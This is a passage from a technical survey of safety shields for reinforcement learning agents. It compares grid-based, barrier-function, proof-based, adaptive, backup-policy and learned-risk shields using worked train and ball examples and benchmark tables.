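Cautious shields were not always safe either. In an aircraft model, the default shield's final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the intended limit of 5%. The agent had often visited one mediocre route, so that route's intervals were narrow and it looked safer than routes with less data. The shield then kept the agent on it. More frequent updates made this worse. The unsafe rate was 12.9% with a new shield every 250 episodes and 7.0% with one every 2,000. In the gravity environment, frequent updates eliminated failures but also most of the reward. These experiments are useful for studying how to explore with an unfinished model, but they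 don't yet provide a shield that an engineer could trust from the first episode.

### Interval models for unknown continuous systems

DARSY is a software tool for continuous systems whose equations and noise are both unknown. It builds on the method of Nazeri and colleagues from the section on reducing the grid, which enlarges each sampled outcome to account for all other starting points in the cell. DARSY uses a small first batch of samples to find the cells an action is likely to reach, and a second, independent batch to compute probability intervals for those cells. It treats any outcome outside them as failure, which is cautious but sound and avoids storing an interval for every pair of cells.

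Badings and colleagues ran 13 benchmarks on a laptop. The table compares guaranteed probabilities of success with the success rate in 1,000 simulated runs:

| System | States in the finite model | Guarantee, 1,000 samples | Guarantee, 10,000 samples | Guarantee, 100,000 samples | Simulated success, 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature control, 4 variables | 20,737 | 0.617 | 0.958 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
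| Dubins car, 3 variables | 127,501 | 0.356 | 0.918 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Mountain car | 250,501 | 0.055 | 0.770 | 0.974 | 1.000 |
| Pendulum with Gaussian noise | 40,201 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.622 | 0.108 |

For the first three systems, 1,000 samples were enough to produce a controller that worked in simulation, and the other 99,000 were needed only to prove that it worked. The pendulum's controller had no proven guarantee and also performed badly, probably because every action had a guarantee of zero, which left the computation no basis for choosing between them. Bounding the probability of reaching whole blocks of cells raised the pendulum's best guarantee from 0.622 to 0.743. This extra step helped noticeably only for the two systems with unbounded Gaussian noise.

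DARSY's best guarantee for the mountain car required 75 billion samples, so the tool, like the method it builds on, needs a fast simulator for systems of this size. It also shifts the risk of model error to the Lipschitz bound, and the guarantee is void if that bound is too small. Systems that bounce have no such bound. For other systems, Badings and colleagues suggest deriving it from expert knowledge or worst-case reasoning, since estimating it from observations requires further assumptions.

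DARSY computes a controller with one action per cell, which would leave a learning agent no choice. But before computing the controller, it produces an interval MDP, the kind of model that robust shielding needs.

### When a camera reports the wrong state

Scarbro and Mangal assume that the dynamics are exactly known and only the perception is unreliable. From labelled examples, they compute an interval for the probability of each observation in each true state. They build on an ordinary shield designed for a visible state. At run time, their shield keeps a range of beliefs about the current state and permits an action only if, under every belief in the range, the probability that the ordinary shield would permit it is at least a chosen threshold β.

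In their worked example there are two states, and the system stays where it is. The shield's current belief gives state 1 a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. An observation arrives that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the lowest new belief in state 1 is

(0.4 · 0.7) / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest, from the opposite ends of the intervals, is about 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1 and β is 0.6, the shield blocks it, although most beliefs in the range would allow it.

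The guarantee weakens quickly as a run gets longer. If the visible-state shield keeps the system safe with probability γ at each step, the run stays safe for *H* steps with probability at least (βγ)^*H*. With γ = 1 and β = 0.95, this lower bound is 36% for 20 steps. Raising it to 99% would require β = 0.9995, and few cameras identify the state that reliably. The theorem also assumes that the shield always allows at least one action.

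The experiments count runs as stuck when it has none. In TaxiNet, an aircraft follows a runway's centreline by camera, and in Obstacle, a robot with only three possible observations crosses a grid of 49 squares. The comparison is with a shield that treats the estimated observation probabilities as exact. Each shield uses the threshold that gave it the fewest failures in 200 runs:

| Benchmark | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
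|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Estimates treated as exact | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| TaxiNet | Whole intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacle | Estimates treated as exact | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacle | Whole intervals | 6% | 80% | 14% |

Using the whole intervals reduces failures in both cases, but in Obstacle it does this by stopping most runs. Stopping may be acceptable for an aircraft on a runway, but what a shield should do when it has no action left is a separate question. On a cart-pole whose observations nearly identify the state, all the shields that could be computed were safe in 97% to 99% of runs, so the extra caution had no benefit. On the largest benchmark, with 344 states, the interval method was too slow to run.

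Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee also requires the true observation probabilities to stay within the intervals during use. The intervals account for the error from having a limited number of examples, but not for a change in conditions, so an engineer who labels images taken in sunshine and then flies in rain has no guarantee. The theorems apply to finite models, so a continuous system needs a separate bound on the error of its grid. The cart-pole's grid divided each variable into only three parts.

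### Is a good enough model realistic?

Brorholt and colleagues (2023) consider it realistic to assume a model, typically one that engineers derive from first principles, because the paper's formalism can represent uncertainties as probabilities. Their examples support this, since the equations of a voltage converter follow from its circuit and manufacturers specify the tolerances of the components. To build a shield that allows no risk, the engineer needs to know even less. For a bouncing ball, the engineer has to know that a bounce loses at most 15% of the ball's speed, but not how often it loses 14%.

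Könighofer and colleagues stress instead that a shield cannot protect against what its model omits. Adding noise to the equations doesn't solve this, because a noisy model of a valve covers a valve that opens a little too far but not one that jams. Samari and colleagues write that available models are often either simplified and incomplete or too complex to use. Even Brorholt and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, write that typical applications of reinforcement learning come without a model. Three of its authors also wrote the 2023 paper, which suggests that they see the two statements as being about different systems.

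The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether someone can list everything that might happen. This is plausible for a converter or a pump in a closed housing, but much less so for a car among pedestrians or a drone that relies on a camera. Learning from data doesn't solve this problem, because the data cannot include an event that didn't occur during collection. In the experiments, the methods above that learn transition probabilities also took their samples from simulators. Their confidence levels describe how well the learned model matches the simulator, which may omit the same events as an engineer's equations.

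Recordings from the real system provide a more direct test. If an engineer records 10,000 independent control periods and every one ends in a predicted cell, the formula from the section on testing gives an upper bound of 0.053% on the rate of wrong predictions, with 99% confidence. At ten decisions a second, that still allows one wrong prediction about every three minutes. Successive periods are also rarely independent, and the bound applies only to the conditions during the recording. The test can expose a wrong parameter or an unmodelled delay within minutes, but it would probably miss a valve that jams once a year.

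## Other ways to build a shield when a grid is too large

An engineer can estimate in advance whether a grid is feasible. With the sampling assumed in the section on reducing the number of cells, a grid over six state variables with 25 slices each takes three weeks to compute per action, and a seventh variable raises this to more than four years. If changing coordinates or splitting the system into smaller ones doesn't bring the number of variables down to about six, it makes sense to give up the grid. When the controller sees only camera images, a grid is infeasible from the start.

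A simple example is enough to compare most of the alternatives. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a train at position *x* with speed *v* that must not pass a point *e*. It can accelerate at *A* or brake at *B*, and its controller decides at least once every *T* seconds. Suppose *A* and *B* are 1 m/s², *T* is 1 second and the train is moving at 20 m/s. It then needs *v*²/(2*B*) = 200 metres to stop.

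### Barrier functions

A barrier function *h* gives every state a number, which is negative outside a chosen set and zero or positive inside it. The set must lie within the safety property, and every state in it must have an input for which

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive constant. As long as the controller uses such inputs, *h* shrinks at most exponentially. It therefore never becomes negative, and the state never leaves the set. A safety filter tests the agent's input against this inequality and, if it fails, substitutes the nearest input that passes.

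For the train, *h* = *e* − *x* − *v*²/(2*B*) is the distance that would remain after full braking. The inequality becomes a limit on the acceleration *a*:

*a* ≤ *B*(α*h*/*v* − 1).

With α = 1, the train may accelerate at up to 1 m/s² if it has 40 metres to spare. With 20 metres to spare, it may hold its speed but not accelerate, and with none it must brake fully.

This calculation assumes the filter acts continuously. If the train accelerates for a full second with 40 metres to spare, it covers 20.5 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 220.5 metres to stop and has only 219.5. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) therefore includes a filter for controllers that act at fixed intervals. If it can find a suitable input, this filter keeps the state in the certified region until the next decision.

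The engineer has to supply the equations of motion, the limits on the inputs and the safe set. Finding *h* is the hard part. The same paper converts the equations into polynomials, then uses sum-of-squares programming to search for a barrier function and a matching controller together. This method looks for a way to write each condition as a sum of squares. Such a sum can't be negative, so finding one proves the condition for the whole region.

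Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates the safe region from the paths the system could take. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that exact versions, like grids, require rapidly increasing computation as dimensions are added. The paper instead trains a neural network on trajectories along the edge of the safe region, and tests the resulting filter on human-driven vehicles at the limits of their handling. A learned function must be separately proved valid. For networks built from ReLU units, which output either their input or zero, *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a condition that holds exactly when the function is valid, and an algorithm that can confirm or refute its validity.

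Hybrid systems add the requirement that no jump may take *h* below zero. For the bouncing ball, this rules out any fixed energy threshold. A ball that falls towards the ground with exactly the threshold energy can lose 28% of it in the bounce, and below four metres the player can't prevent this. A valid function would have to treat rising and falling balls differently. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (2026) constructs a filter of this kind for hybrid systems, and the researchers know of no similar construction in the literature.

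### Proofs about hybrid programs

An engineer can also prove a control rule safe in differential dynamic logic, a logic for hybrid systems. The claim has the form

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)\*] Safe.

It means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies Init, it is safe after any number of rounds of control and motion. Ctrl describes a set of permitted actions rather than a single choice. The train may always brake, and it may accelerate if

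*x* + *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*B*) ≤ *e*.

The left side is the point where the train would stop if it accelerated for one full period and then braked. At 20 m/s, this rule permits acceleration if at least 241 metres remain.

The proof needs an invariant, a condition that stays true in every round. Here the invariant is *x* + *v*²/(2*B*) ≤ *e*, which describes the same set as *h* ≥ 0. The engineer has to show that the invariant implies safety, that every permitted action preserves it, and that at least one action is always available. The safe cells of a grid meet the same requirements, but this proof covers infinitely many states and all positive values of *A*, *B* and *T*, so a train with weaker brakes needs no new computation.

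The program KeYmaera X checks the proofs. Mitsch describes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* how a companion tool, ModelPlex, turns the model into a formula that a controller can evaluate from its measurements with little computation. The controller can use the formula to check the agent's choices and whether the environment still behaves as the model allows.

Mitsch objects that reachability analysis in practice gives guarantees for at most a few seconds, because the sets enclosing the reachable states grow too large. A grid-based shield avoids this problem because it needs those sets for only one control period, and the safety game then extends the guarantee to unlimited time.

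A proof requires someone with the expertise to come up with the rule and the invariant, and it doesn't show that the rule is as permissive as it could be.

### Proofs that adapt to measurements

Suppose the slope of the track is unknown and could reduce the train's braking by up to 0.5 m/s². A fixed shield has to allow 400 metres for stopping, the distance needed in the worst case. If measurements showed that the slope reduces braking by at most 0.1 m/s² along the stretch ahead, 222 metres would be enough.

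Feng and colleagues prove the shield safe for every valid bound on the unknown quantity, then tighten the bound while the train runs. Each measurement of the slope's effect contains random noise, and the effect changes by at most *k* per metre. A measurement taken *d* metres away therefore needs a margin of *kd*, plus a margin for the noise. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, an average of *n* measurements needs a noise margin of

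σ*z*/√*n*,

where *z* depends on the accepted chance of error. For a chance of one in a million, *z* is 4.75. With σ = 0.1 m/s², a single measurement needs a margin of 0.48 m/s² and an average of 25 needs 0.1. However, using more measurements means including some from farther away, which increases the other margin.

Each new estimate uses up part of a safety budget ε, and when the budget runs out, the shield makes no more statistical estimates. The paper proves that the system stays safe throughout with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This holds only if the agent chooses which measurements to average without seeing their values and doesn't reuse any of them in a later control cycle, since it could otherwise select the most favourable ones.

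The researchers trained agents on four tasks, one of them with two kinds of track:

| Task | Return, no shield | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield | Crashes in training, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on varied tracks, regular slopes | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
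| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

No shielded agent crashed, and shielding added at most 15% to the training time. The robot never learned to cross the river with the fixed shield, because that shield could not locate the bridge. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until the bridge came into view.

For all tasks except the first, the budget was one in ten million per episode. The aircraft trained for 400,000 steps in episodes of at most 40, so it completed at least 10,000 episodes. If it completed exactly that many, the bound on the probability of a failure at any time in training would be 0.1%.

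### Language models as provers

Language models can now write many of these proofs. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, to KeYmaera X. GPT-5 proposes a proof and KeYmaera X runs it. If the proof fails, GPT-5 summarises what went wrong and tries again. Its mistakes waste time but can't produce a false proof, as long as KeYmaera X works correctly.

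The test cases were a predator–prey population, a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction, a reactor's coolant system and a nonlinear oscillator. KeYmaera X's own automation proved none of them. With GPT-5, KeYmaera X proved all five, but it proved only two when the researchers replaced the summaries with a full list of past attempts. They ran two sets of four parallel attempts per case, and nine of the ten sets found a proof. Each successful set cost $2 to $7 and took 17 to 47 minutes. A human expert had needed three days for the coolant system.

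The researchers also gave the language model a short description of the strategy they wanted and had it work out which actions to permit. This succeeded in four cases, at a cost of $0.70 to $5.50 each. For the coolant system, the attempt used up its $10 budget without producing a result.

The output is a set of permitted choices, so it can serve as a shield, but it may leave an agent very little freedom. In the predator–prey case, a forest department can add animals but not remove them, and must keep both species above a minimum. The strategy brings both populations to the point where they stay constant, so it permits exactly one number of new animals for each species. If a count is slightly off, the populations start to rise and fall. One may then be above its target at the next decision, and in that case the strategy permits nothing.

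### Checking that a backup controller can recover

The train's rule for accelerating is a formula that checks whether the brakes could still stop the train afterwards. A more complicated system may have no such formula, but a computer can estimate at run time whether the system could still avoid failure. *RECREG* does this with two learned policies, one trained to pursue the reward and the other, the backup policy, trained only to avoid failure. At each step, the shield estimates the probability of failure if the agent took its proposed action and the backup policy took over from then on. If that probability is below the budget for the step, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

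The safety proof holds for any reward-seeking policy, and the backup policy only has to be good enough in the starting states. But a weaker backup policy makes the shield stricter. If the train's backup braked at 0.5 m/s² instead of 1, the train would need at least about 462 metres left to accelerate, instead of 241.

When the transition probabilities are known, the shield can compute all the risks before training, and the guarantee holds from the first episode. When they are not, the method can estimate them from experience. The guarantee then requires a number of visits to each state and action that grows with

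(*H*/ε′)² · |*S*| · ln(|*A*||*S*|/δ),

where |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions, *H* is the number of steps within which a danger must show itself, ε′ is the accepted error in the risk, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For 1,000 states, 4 actions, *H* = 20, ε′ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this is about five trillion, before a constant factor. In practice, then, the evidence for the estimated version comes from its test results.

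With known probabilities, the method scored higher in all four shared test environments than the 2025 risk-budget shield from the section on noise. In a grid world with coloured bombs, for example, it scored 26.3 against 19.0. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to their agent's simpler choice, since it doesn't have to divide a budget among all possible next states.

They also suggest a less cautious variant that subtracts only each step's immediate risk of failure from the budget. The proof doesn't cover this variant, and as described it can exceed the permitted risk when failures are delayed. In the earlier example with four decisions, suppose that action B causes damage one time in ten and the crash follows a step later. B then has no immediate risk, so taking it never reduces the budget. The agent could take B every time and fail with a probability of 34%, although only 10% is permitted.

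The proofs require a finite number of states. For larger problems, the researchers use DreamerV3, a method that learns a simulator from experience, and check the backup policy in simulated runs. This version works directly from images. In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent had to bring rescued divers to the surface within 30 steps. It seldom broke this rule and outscored the methods the researchers compared it with. The guarantee depends on the learned simulator being accurate, which the researchers assume.

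### Shields based on learned risk

A shield can also use a learned estimate of risk instead of a simulator. In *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025), a neural network called the critic estimates the lowest expected cost that the agent can still achieve after each action. Costs represent safety violations, and the agent has a budget for them. If the agent's plan would exceed the budget on average, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost.

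Suppose the budget is 0.5 and the agent wants to take an action that costs 1, while a safe alternative costs 0. The shield makes the agent choose each action with probability 0.5. The average cost is 0.5, which is within the budget, but half of all runs still incur a cost of 1. This kind of shield is therefore better suited to limiting wear or minor speeding than to preventing collisions.

The expected total cost is at most

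budget + 2Δ/(1 − γ),

where Δ is the critic's largest error and γ, slightly below 1, is the factor by which costs count less with each step into the future. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 could add 10 to the cost, as much as the whole budget in four of the six test tasks. Δ is the largest error over all states and actions, so checking the critic on a sample of them can't establish it.

The six tasks come from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robots with continuous states and actions, and each result is an average of three training runs. The method stayed within the budget throughout training on the two speed-limit tasks, and after a few steps on the two tasks that involved driving in circles. It was less reliable on the two tasks with obstacles, where the only competing method that was always safe earned almost no reward.

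### Running the shield only where it is needed

A shield that has to calculate its answer at every step can be slow. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this cost by first finding out where a trained network needs no shield:

1. A program divides the network's possible inputs into boxes and tests samples from each one.
2. A verifier called Marabou tries to prove that the network acts safely in every box that passed. Any box where it finds a counterexample counts as unsafe.
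3. Another program merges the unsafe boxes, about 60,000 in one task, into fewer and larger ones. These may include some safe inputs, which only means that the shield runs more often than necessary.
4. In use, the shield runs only when the input lies in one of the merged boxes.

The safety condition in the second step must be at least as strict as the shield's rule. If the verifier only ruled out immediate collisions, the network could steer into a state where a later collision is unavoidable.

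The researchers tested five trained networks on each of two navigation tasks:

| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time with the shield always on, relative to no shield | 31 to 40 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Share of decisions for which the guided shield runs | 29% to 45% | 1% to 62% |
| Computing time with the guided shield, relative to no shield | 13 to 22 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

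Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per network in Particle World. The researchers skipped it in Mapless Navigation, so samples are the only evidence that the network there is safe without the shield. Samples may not be enough, because in Particle World the verifier found inputs that lead to a collision for each of the five networks, even though none of them collided in 100 random trials.

This method is more useful for shields that solve formulas or simulate a backup controller at every step than for grid-based shields, which would gain little because looking up a cell is already fast. It doesn't replace a grid. The engineer has to repeat the verification whenever the network changes, so the method suits finished agents better than agents in training.

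### Comparing the methods

The two grid-based shields in the table are for the same ball and use the same grid. All other figures come from different systems and computers, so they don't show which method is faster.

| Method | Model needed | Guarantee | Permissiveness | Offline cost | Online cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with enclosing sets | All possible outcomes | No failure, for unlimited time | The most that the grid and the computed sets allow | 41 hours for the ball | One lookup |
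| Grid with sampling | A simulator | A bound on the failure rate, from tests | At least that of an exact shield on the same grid, but may include unsafe actions | 19 minutes for the ball | One lookup |
| Barrier function | Equations of motion and input limits | No failure, if the function is valid and the filter always finds an input | Depends on the function and on α | A search for the function | A small optimisation |
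| Proof | A hybrid program | No failure, for unlimited time | Depends on the rule | Three days for an expert, or 6 to 7 dollars with a language model, for the coolant system | One formula |
| Adaptive proof | A hybrid program with bounds on its unknowns | Safe with a probability of at least 1 − ε | Increases with measurements | A proof for all valid bounds | Up to 15% more training time |
| Backup policy | Transition probabilities, or data to estimate them | A limit on the probability of failure, if the risks are correct | Depends on the backup policy and the step budgets | Computing the risks, or training | A lookup, or simulated runs |
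| Learned risk | None | A limit on the average cost, which rises with the critic's error | Risky actions allowed within the average | Training the critic | Running the networks |
| Verification-guided | A trained network and a shield | That of the shield, if the verification is complete | That of the shield, or more | 1.4 to 2.3 hours in Particle World | 13 to 22 times the unshielded time in Particle World |

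An engineer who can write down the equations should try a barrier function or a proof first, since both can rule out failure entirely. A proof is usually better if the system jumps, and it is much easier to attempt now that a language model can do part of the work. An engineer without equations has to settle for a limit on the probability of failure or on the average cost. Heck and colleagues' impossibility result implies that a shield that limits the probability may also have to block some safe agents.
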